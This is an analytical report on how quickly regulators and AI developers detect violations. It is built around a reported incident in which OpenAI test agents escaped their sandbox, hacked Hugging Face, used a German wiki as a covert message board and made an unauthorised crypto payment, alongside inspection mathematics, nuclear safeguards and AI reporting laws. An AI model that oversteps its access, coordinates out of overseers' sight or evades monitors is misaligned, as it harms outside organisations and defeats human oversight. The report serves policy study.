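| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected | Neither company knew of OpenAI's role |
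| 19 July | A third alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI knew of the agents' activity in its own systems, but not of the link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found the link, told Hugging Face and took its first containment measures | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public and regulators |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | |

The victim noticed the attack before the company responsible for it did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dated the discovery only to "earlier this week", but it later published a more detailed timeline. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face had told the police by 16 July, without knowing who the attacker was.

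### What the delay was on each clock

The next table counts calendar days, except for the response to the third alert.

| Who is measured | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: disclosure after finding the link | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| OpenAI: response to the third alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5.5 hours |
| Hugging Face: containment after the compromise began | 11 July | 13 July | 2 days |
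| OpenAI: detection after the compromise began | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| OpenAI: detection after the agents reached the internet | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| OpenAI: detection after the second alert | 5 July | 19 July | 14 days |
| OpenAI: detection after the first alert | 27 June | 19 July | 22 days |
| OpenAI: detection after its team's first observation | About 26 May | 19 July | About 54 days |
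| State authorities: lawsuit after OpenAI's disclosure | 21 July | 16 November | 118 days |

OpenAI looks quick or slow depending on which row is used. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduced a statement in which the company said it had "disclosed publicly the very next day". That is correct if the delay is counted from 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, put the delay at a week, counting from the end of the breach to the day OpenAI found the link. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted from the earlier alerts. All three are accurate, but the one-day figure measures only how promptly OpenAI went public once it knew. By then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own systems.

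The start date of the incident is also debatable. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* gives 11 July, which its editors inferred from Hugging Face's account of a weekend intrusion. Hugging Face's own timeline, as noze reports it, starts on 9 July, which means the company took four and a half days to contain the attack instead of two. The right start date depends on the rule in question. If the violation is unauthorised access to another company's systems, 9 or 11 July is reasonable. If it is testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, as California alleges, the violation began before any agent reached Hugging Face. The choice of period to investigate matters too. OpenAI asked the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes all three alerts.

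The two early alerts deserve the most weight in judging OpenAI, because they came before the harm. The first, on 27 June, came 14 days before the compromise of Hugging Face, and the second, on 5 July, came six days before it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Because warnings look clearer in hindsight, an evaluator would need to know how many similar alerts staff received that month, and how many were harmless, to judge the decision of 27 June fairly. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for 5 July, when staff found a serious compromise of an internal system, yet the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time the significance of the messages the agents were sending each other. An internal team had seen such messages in May, so part of the delay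 arose because the people who could act on this information did not receive it.

OpenAI also estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the breach. If the breach began on 11 July, that would have been at least nine days before the alert on 19 July. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the event, for a case it already understood. An earlier alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had let the tests continue or resume after two alerts. A new rule addresses this more directly. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Planted tests could measure both how often the monitor raises an alert and how quickly staff respond.

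The authorities' response time is counted from a later date. No regulator discovered the incident through an inspection. State officials could have learned of OpenAI's role by 21 July at the latest, when OpenAI (2026) announced it publicly, ten days after the compromise began. This does not settle whether California law required OpenAI to tell the state directly.

The authorities' response time depends on what counts as formal action. On 4 August, 14 days after the disclosure, state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). On 24 August, 34 days after the disclosure, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it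 endangered the public*, California announced its own investigation and served a subpoena in September. It sued 118 days after the disclosure. A letter takes far less preparation than a lawsuit, so the 14 days and the 118 days do not show that one office was faster than another. California's attorney general says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about its incidents. If so, the company may have caused some of the state's delay.

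### Old incidents that came to light later

After July, OpenAI reviewed the records of past training and testing runs and found more incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's public list had grown to 19 by mid-October. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. For example, a model made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September, 67 to 96 days later.

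These findings resemble the six old cases in the invented example. They would have raised OpenAI's average detection delay for August and September, just as the company was searching more thoroughly. The long delays are good evidence that its monitoring in May and June was poor, but they don't show that it was still poor in September.

The newest incident on the list took place on 6 October, and OpenAI disclosed it within ten days. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because the list was published in mid-October and could include recent incidents only if they were found quickly. An incident from early October that takes three months to find would be missing from it.

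The time from discovery to disclosure can also mislead when incidents are published in batches. On 16 September, OpenAI published six incidents alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its voluntary policy for disclosing cases in which models act against their developers' intentions. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, which leave gaps of 114, 69 and 38 days. Later discoveries were certain to have shorter gaps because all six incidents were published on the same day, so the decline doesn't show that OpenAI was disclosing incidents faster.

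The list omits any incidents OpenAI has yet to find or has chosen not to publish. In November, California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He may have defined incidents more broadly than OpenAI did. If not, the 19 published cases were less than a quarter of the known total, and their average delay could differ greatly from the average for all 80.

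## Judging whether detection comes in time for a remedy

To judge a detection delay, an evaluator has to ask what the regulator could still do about the violation on the day it found out. After eight months, a shop that sold paint without a warning label can still add the label, and most buyers will have come to no harm. The same delay can be disastrous if a factory sold contaminated baby food, because babies will already have eaten it.

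### What each remedy can still achieve

| Remedy | Last moment at which it helps | What it achieves once the harm is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | Before the violation has done all its harm | Nothing, unless the firm would repeat the violation |
| Correction, such as a repair or clean-up | While a repair is still possible | Nothing for damage beyond repair |
| Recall | While some buyers have not yet used the product and the seller can reach them | Protection for those buyers only |
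| Compensation | While victims can still sue and the violator can pay | Money for victims, which can replace lost income but not a life |
| Surrender of profits | While the agency can still sue and the violator still has the money | Removal of the gain from the violation |
| Fine | While the agency can still sue and the violator can pay | Deterrence of later violations |

After 20 months of discharges from the plating workshop, the agency can still take back the $10,000 the workshop saved, add a fine and make the owner clean the riverbed. If the metals have damaged a neighbour's kidneys, compensation may pay for treatment, but it can't restore the kidneys.

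Stop orders, corrections and recalls reduce the harm itself, so they depend on early detection. A regulator can still order payments after irreversible harm, but a fine only deters later violations and does not help the victims of the current one. Late detection therefore still has some value, so an evaluator should report both the share of all violations that the regulator ever finds, which matters for deterrence, and the share that it finds while it can still prevent the harm.

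### The chance of detection before the deadline

Suppose the owner of a warehouse stops maintaining a solvent tank, which will burst after six months and poison the groundwater. An agency inspects the warehouse once a year, and each inspection has a 50% chance of finding the fault (q = 0.5). If the tank never burst, inspectors would have a 97% chance of finding the fault within five years. But there is only a 50% chance that an inspection takes place before the tank bursts, and a 50% chance that the inspector then notices the fault. The chance of detection in time is therefore 25%, so three in four such tanks burst.

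If the deadline L is no longer than the time T between inspections, the chance of detection in time is

q × L ÷ T,

which is 0.5 × 6 ÷ 12 = 0.25 for the tank. If exactly n inspections fall before the deadline, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table compares several schedules. The expected delay is the one that would result if the tank never burst.

| Inspections | Expected delay | Chance of detection within six months |
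|---|---|---|
| Once a year, q = 0.5 | 18 months | 25% |
| Once a year, q = 1 | 6 months | 50% |
| Twice a year, q = 0.5 | 9 months | 50% |
| Four times a year, q = 0.3 | 8.5 months | 51% |
| Once a month, q = 0.5 | 1.5 months | 98% |
| Random times, once a year on average, q = 0.5 | 24 months | 22% |

With perfect annual inspections, the expected delay is exactly six months, the same as the deadline, but half of the tanks still burst before anyone visits. An average delay that matches the deadline is therefore not a sign of success. Only more frequent visits can raise the chance of detecting a problem in time above 50%, because even better inspectors can't save a tank that bursts before they arrive.

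These figures assume that the neglect begins at a random moment. An owner who knows the date of the annual inspection can begin the day after it and face no risk of detection for a year. If visits are completely random, the owner can't reduce the risk of detection by choosing when to start, and the chance of detection in time falls only from 25% to 22%.

The agency also needs time to act. If it takes two months to obtain an order and empty the tank, inspectors have to find the fault within four months, and the chance of that falls to 17%. If the tank leaked steadily for six months instead of bursting, a timely detection would come after three months on average and prevent half the harm from that leak. Annual inspections would then prevent only an eighth of the total harm, even if the agency could stop each leak immediately.

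### Time limits in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, plans its inspections around deadlines of this kind. Its inspectors check whether states have taken nuclear material from civilian plants to make weapons, which the agency calls diversion. A warning is most useful before the state has a bomb, so the agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It cautiously assumes that the state has already built and tested its secret workshops and made all the weapon's other parts.

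The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives these "conversion times" and a goal for detection. The 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
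| Uranium with little or no enrichment | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals apply to the sudden removal of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The agency may allow more time in states where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material. The 2022 glossary also describes targets for the probability of detecting a diversion within a set period, which is the same kind of figure as the 25% for the tank.

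Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the agency's detection goals allow too much time. He accepted its estimate that metal can be made into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, since he calculated that American scientists took nine days at most to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. But the detection goal for this material is a month. If inspectors came every 30 days and never missed a diversion, they would have a one in three chance of arriving within ten days of it. He added that even a month is far too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff must report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before anyone can put pressure on the state. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not have a bomb's worth of such material.

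Detection has sometimes taken much longer than the goals allow. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes a leak at THORP, a British plant that extracted plutonium from spent fuel. A broken pipe released liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities, and eight months passed before the operator's accounts showed a discrepancy in 2005. European inspectors, who work to the same one-month standard as the IAEA, had also missed the leak. The liquid had stayed inside the plant, but the accounts would not have revealed a theft of the same size any sooner.

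An alarm also takes time to resolve. By 1994, the operator of a Japanese fuel plant could not account for 69 kg of plutonium, much of which had stuck to the equipment. After the discrepancy became public, the operator spent more than two years and $100 million reducing it to less than 10 kg, which could still have been enough for a bomb. Inspectors could not rule out a diversion during that time.

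More frequent checks would also produce more false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA's expert advisers recommend a false-alarm rate below 5%. If a plant had a 5% chance of a false alarm in each monthly check, it would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Each false alarm can interrupt production, and staff who hear too many may ignore a real one.

*The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that no nuclear material had been diverted than on deterring diversion through early detection. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the IAEA's overall evaluations also give more weight to whether a significant quantity has gone missing over the year than to whether inspectors would have noticed quickly.

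A time limit on inspections can reveal a failure of oversight before anyone has found a violation. Inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month. They have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile since Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026 the check was about 16 months overdue, a gap that a count of detected diversions would not show. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* puts the stockpile at 440.9 kg and reports that the U.N. nuclear agency can't rule out diversion.

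### When the agency can no longer sue or collect

In the United States, most federal agencies that want to fine a violator must sue within five years. In *Gabelli v. SEC*, the SEC sued in April 2008 over alleged fraud between 1999 and August 2002, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Rejects SEC's Ability to Seek Civil Penalties*. The SEC argued that the five years should start when it discovered the fraud. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2013 that they start when the fraud occurs, according to SCOTUSblog's *Gabelli v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

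Courts often start the time limit for private victims to sue when they discover the fraud. The SEC's five-year limit for seeking a fine starts at the violation itself, so a violator who hides a fraud for five years escapes the fine entirely. Carrier Management (2013) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reason for treating the SEC differently: "The government is a different kind of plaintiff". The SEC's job is to root out fraud, and it has legal tools for doing so. Roberts also objected that starting the SEC's limit at discovery would leave defendants exposed for an uncertain further period. Velikonja (2019), in *Public Enforcement After Kokesh*, calls the result a legal fiction that the government should reasonably discover every violation when it happens.

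The agency has less than five years to detect a violation because it also needs time to investigate. If it needs two years to prepare a lawsuit, it has to find the violation within three. Under annual inspections with a q of 0.5, one violation in eight would still be undetected after three years.

In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court applied the same five-year limit to orders to surrender profits. Charles Kokesh could therefore keep most of the $35 million he had taken from investors. The SEC estimated that the decision had cost it $1.1 billion within about two years. Velikonja thinks that figure is almost certainly too high, because the SEC often waives payment from defendants who are bankrupt or otherwise unable to pay. In 2021 Congress gave the SEC ten years to recover profits from intentional fraud, but kept the five-year limit on fines.

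Late detection contributes to violators' inability to pay, because it gives them more time to spend the money or move it abroad. An agency that wins its case within the legal time limit may still find nothing to collect.

### Whether larger fines can offset rare detection

A regulator that detects few violations can try to compensate with larger fines. If a violation does harm worth h, the regulator sets the fine at h ÷ p, where p is the detection rate. The expected penalty is then p × (h ÷ p) = h, so a firm violates only if it gains more than the harm it causes. Economists call 1 ÷ p the multiplier. At a detection rate of 5%, the multiplier is 20, and a firm caught doing $1 million of harm would pay $20 million.

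The regulator has to know p to set the multiplier. The earlier random sample of 100 firms gave a range for p of 10% to 32%, which implies a multiplier between about 3 and 10. Many laws, including most AI laws, also cap fines, and a court may be reluctant to make one firm pay 20 times the harm it did.

A firm can't pay a fine larger than its assets, so raising the statutory fine beyond that point doesn't add deterrence. If a firm has assets of A and the detection rate is p, its expected penalty is at most p × A. With a detection rate of 5% and assets of $10 million, that is $500,000. To deter the firm from a violation worth $2 million, the regulator needs a detection rate above 20%.

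Large fines can also lead firms to spend more on concealment. *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) gives examples of how firms make themselves hard to inspect. A firm can set up spotless sections of a plant to show inspectors, or buy the surrounding land so that inspectors with remote sensors have to stand farther away. One American chemical company fought a long court case over the EPA's use of aerial photography.

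Suppose a factory would gain $1 million by not treating its waste and has a 20% chance of being caught. It can lower that chance to 5% by spending $500,000 on concealment. The table gives its expected profit from each choice.

| Fine | Comply | Violate openly | Violate and conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $0 | $400,000 | $350,000 |
| $6 million | $0 | −$200,000 | $200,000 |
| $11 million | $0 | −$1.2 million | −$50,000 |

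When the fine is $3 million, the factory violates openly. If it couldn't hide its violations, any fine above $5 million would deter it. But when the regulator doubles the fine to $6 million, the factory keeps violating and starts hiding its violations. The detection rate falls from 20% to 5%, and the expected penalty halves from $600,000 to $300,000. The factory complies only if the fine is above $10 million.

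Heyes shows that the effect can be worse. In his model, a firm chooses how much to spend on preventing pollution and how much on avoiding detection. If each extra dollar of concealment cuts the chance of detection by a larger percentage than the last, higher fines make the firm spend more on concealment and less on prevention. More frequent inspections have the same effect. More thorough inspections always make the firm spend more on prevention, because they make concealment less effective. This counts against four short inspections a year wherever firms can easily hide things from a hurried inspector.

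The harm from higher fines or more frequent inspections may take years to appear. A firm can be more careful immediately, but it may have to wait until it replaces equipment to make its plant harder to inspect. An evaluation in the first year could therefore find a success that later fades.

### Approval before the harm

If detection is likely to come too late and fines can't deter enough firms, a government can require approval before an activity starts. In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations in comparing such advance regulation with liability, under which a firm pays for harm after causing it.

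Liability works better than regulation when firms know more about their own risks than the regulator does. A firm that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to choose sensible precautions, while a poorly informed regulator may demand too much or too little. Liability is also cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with cases where somebody suffers harm.

Regulation has the advantage over liability when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might do. Suppose a firm with assets of $10 million runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost $1 billion. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm expects to pay only $100,000, so it won't spend $1 million on a precaution that would remove the risk. Regulation also has the advantage when firms are likely to escape a lawsuit, for example because an illness appears decades later and nobody can trace its cause. Shavell concluded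 that many activities call for both regulation and liability.

If a firm can pay in full and victims can always identify it, liability gives it the right incentive even for harm that nobody can undo, so irreversibility is not itself one of the four considerations. But very large irreversible harms usually exceed what any firm can pay, and money compensates poorly for the loss of a life.

Merger control is an example of advance regulation. Once two companies have combined their factories, staff and customer lists, a court can hardly separate them again. Since the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States have had to notify the federal competition authorities first and usually wait at least 30 days. The authorities learn of every notified merger before it happens, so they can fail only by misjudging it. They investigate only a few per cent in depth,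 but the rest have to wait too.

Delay is one of the main drawbacks of advance approval. If a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, a year's delay leads to about 1,000 deaths, and nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. Applying also costs money, which large companies can afford more easily than new competitors. Reviewers also block some harmless products, especially if the public blames them for every harmful product they approve and never notices the good ones they reject.

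A rough calculation can show when a review is worth these costs. Suppose companies propose 1,000 products, ten of which would each do serious harm within six months. A review would stop eight of the ten, while annual inspections with a q of 0.5 would catch an average of 2.5 in time. The review would therefore prevent harm from about 5.5 more products than inspections would. But it would also block 50 harmless products worth $5 million each, and cost $200,000 in fees and delay for each of the 1,000 products. The total cost would be $450 million, so the review would be worthwhile only if each harmful product would do more than about $82 million of harm. If 100 of the products were harmful instead of ten, the threshold would be about $8 million. The review would be much harder to justify if a recall could undo most of the harm.

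### Which AI harms leave time for a remedy

The remedies that remain for an AI model depend largely on who holds its weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model over the internet can withdraw it or block a dangerous use within hours. That prevents further harm through the service, but can't undo what users or the model have already done. OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack had ended. Stopping the tests could still protect other companies, but it was too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

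If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. The developer can delete its download page, but it can't recall the copies or force their owners to install a correction. A regulator that discovers a dangerous ability the next day can fine the developer or forbid its next release, but it is too late to stop the model from spreading, however good the regulator's inspections are.

However, months may pass between a model's publication and its first misuse, and in that time software companies can repair the flaws it could be used to exploit. An evaluator should therefore set one deadline for stopping the spread of the weights and a later one for protecting potential victims.

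Theft has a similar result, since a thief who returns the weights can keep a copy. The deadline for detection is therefore the end of the first complete transfer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in a little over two hours. No schedule of human inspections can meet that deadline. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes about nine days, and daily traffic checks would have several chances to stop it. A regulator can therefore make timely detection more likely by requiring measures that slow the harm, as well as by requiring faster detection.

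Shavell's considerations give some support to requiring approval before the most capable models are published. The harm could exceed the developer's assets, and victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used. However, developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, and a review before release may miss abilities that users discover later. Delay also hinders researchers and small companies that need weights they can run and modify themselves.

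The case for approval is weaker for hosted models, because the developer can still withdraw them if problems appear. Among hosted models, it is strongest for those that could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed.

One compromise is for the developer to host a model for a trial period before publishing its weights. If users and testers have a 20% chance each month of discovering a dangerous ability, a six-month trial gives them a 74% chance of discovering it while the developer can still withhold the weights. If the model is harmless, the trial delays everyone who would have used its weights safely by six months.

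## What AI laws let regulators find, and how soon

When an AI developer has lost control of a model, regulators have mostly found out because somebody told them. Four laws set out who must report such incidents involving the most capable models, and how quickly: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act. Only the EU and California laws were in force in December 2026.

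### What each law requires

The AI Act's strictest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. The Californian and Illinois laws apply to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of their requirements fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

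California's terms below come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and Illinois's come from the law firm Cooley. New York's are those Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act |
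|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents to whom | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Large developers, to the state | Frontier developers, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| What starts the clock | A serious incident | Discovery of a critical safety incident | The developer's finding that an incident occurred | Facts that support a reasonable belief in an incident |
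| Time allowed | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code adds deadlines such as 5 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| What the regulator can examine | Documents it requests, and the model itself | Incident reports and quarterly risk summaries | Incident reports and published safety plans | Incident reports, quarterly risk summaries and yearly independent audits |
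| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not stated in Cooley's summary |
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

In practice, none of these reporting periods starts before the developer notices the incident, so the regulator's detection delay is the time the developer takes to notice plus the time it takes to report. OpenAI took nine days, from 11 to 20 July, to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Even if it had reported the incident that day, the report would have come a week after the attack ended. If all four laws had applied and the reporting periods had started on 20 July, its reports would have been due by 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July under the EU code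 and 4 August in California.

The Illinois deadline is harder to delay than California's, because it runs from when the developer knows enough to suspect an incident. California's runs from discovery, which favours a developer that investigates slowly. Under the Illinois rule, a prosecutor might argue that OpenAI knew enough on 5 July, when its staff found a compromised internal system.

The EU deadlines in days come from a voluntary code of practice. The code gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Google and Microsoft have signed the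 code, but Meta has not. If Meta reported an incident late, the AI Office would have to show that the delay was "undue".

The AI Office also has by far the strongest powers to investigate for itself. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can test a model through the developer's interface, ask for the source code and appoint independent experts. It can also inspect premises and interview people, although Mondaq describes those powers only for finished AI systems, such as a chatbot, not for the underlying models. SB 53 gives California no comparable right to test a model. Illinois will rely on private auditors, who must check each large developer every year. The developer then has 30 days to send the state the audit report and publish a redacted version.

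The detection rate, p, will differ between duties. Anyone can see whether a developer has published its safety plan or a summary of its training data, so a regulator with a complete list of developers can find nearly every missing document. But a developer's own staff are the main people who can see whether it follows its plan, protects its weights and reports every incident. A single detection rate for a whole law would combine these duties, and a regulator could raise it by finding more missing documents.

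### Incidents that the laws may not cover

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is injured. But the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so a state lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to prove the higher risk.

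New York's and Illinois's laws may not close the gap. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those at OpenAI. He wants legislators to extend them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but that there is more to do.

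Such a gap is easy to overlook in enforcement statistics, because a developer that has no duty to report an incident commits no violation by staying silent, so V doesn't increase. California could detect every breach of its reporting duty, a p of 100%, and still never learn of an attack like the one in July.

In the EU, the dispute is about whether incidents involving models still in testing must be reported. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not be covered. The mix of models involved also complicates the question. OpenAI blamed a combination that included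 GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI named an unreleased research model as chiefly responsible.

The Commission takes the broad view. It told *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. OpenAI reported the July attack to the AI Office anyway, so the disagreement did not have to be resolved.

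### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said on 26 August that the Commission had used the new powers for the first time that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post she published the following weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

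The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety: how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

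The Commission had little difficulty detecting the missing summaries. The duty to publish them began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Some of the companies may not have broken any rule, because they have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

In September the Commission had to deal with two incidents that outside researchers had revealed. One concerned DseWiki, a German site for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to the site, which they used as a message board, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Two days later, Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when.

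Outsiders need that date to judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". If the report arrived in the first week of September, the Commission's detection delay was almost four months. The Next Web cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leaders knew of the incident weeks before they mentioned it publicly.

The other incident concerned RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In May, it suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the library and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says that its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

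Commission spokesperson Regnier confirmed that OpenAI filed no incident report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article also says OpenAI did not report the German wiki incident, but the evidence for RubyGems is stronger because Regnier confirmed it directly. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly. The Act does not say precisely how serious an incident must be, so it is unclear whether OpenAI violated it by not reporting.

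The Financial Express reported that Commission officials said on 31 July they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had both hacked into outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that both companies had also received formal requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews article, the AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the October news may only have revealed who received them. Treating it as evidence of a second round could mean counting the same requests twice.

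The European Commission has announced no fine and no restriction on a model under its AI Act enforcement powers. This fits the approach described in its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which is to start with informal talks with developers and use formal powers if talks are not enough. Talks may fix problems sooner than a legal case would, but outsiders can't count the problems or check whether they were fixed.

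The AI Office is also small. In July a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

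### What an information request can reveal

An information request is a letter with questions and a deadline. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The letter must state its legal basis, its purpose, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

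Such a letter is an effective way to expose missing paperwork. A developer that has never assessed the risk of theft must admit it, invent an assessment or leave the question unanswered, and it risks a fine in each case. Its answers also commit it to claims that may later be proved false. For example, if it tells the Commission that it reviews every severe security alert within an hour, a leak or lawsuit may show that it doesn't. The AI Office can also send the same questions to several developers to see whose precautions are unusually weak.

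A developer can report only what it knows. If the Commission had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI could honestly have answered no, because it did not find the link to Hugging Face until three days later. The sensitivity of a request, q, is close to zero for incidents that the developer has missed. It is also low for incidents that the developer has decided to hide, unless somebody else knows about them. A written description of a security system also cannot show whether the system works.

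Requests are also too slow to stop an attack that is over in two days, because the developer needs time to answer and the AI Office needs time to read the answer. If a company ignores the first letter, the Commission can send another, and Euractiv reports that the company risks a fine only after that. Mondaq describes a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for ignoring a request and mentions no second letter.

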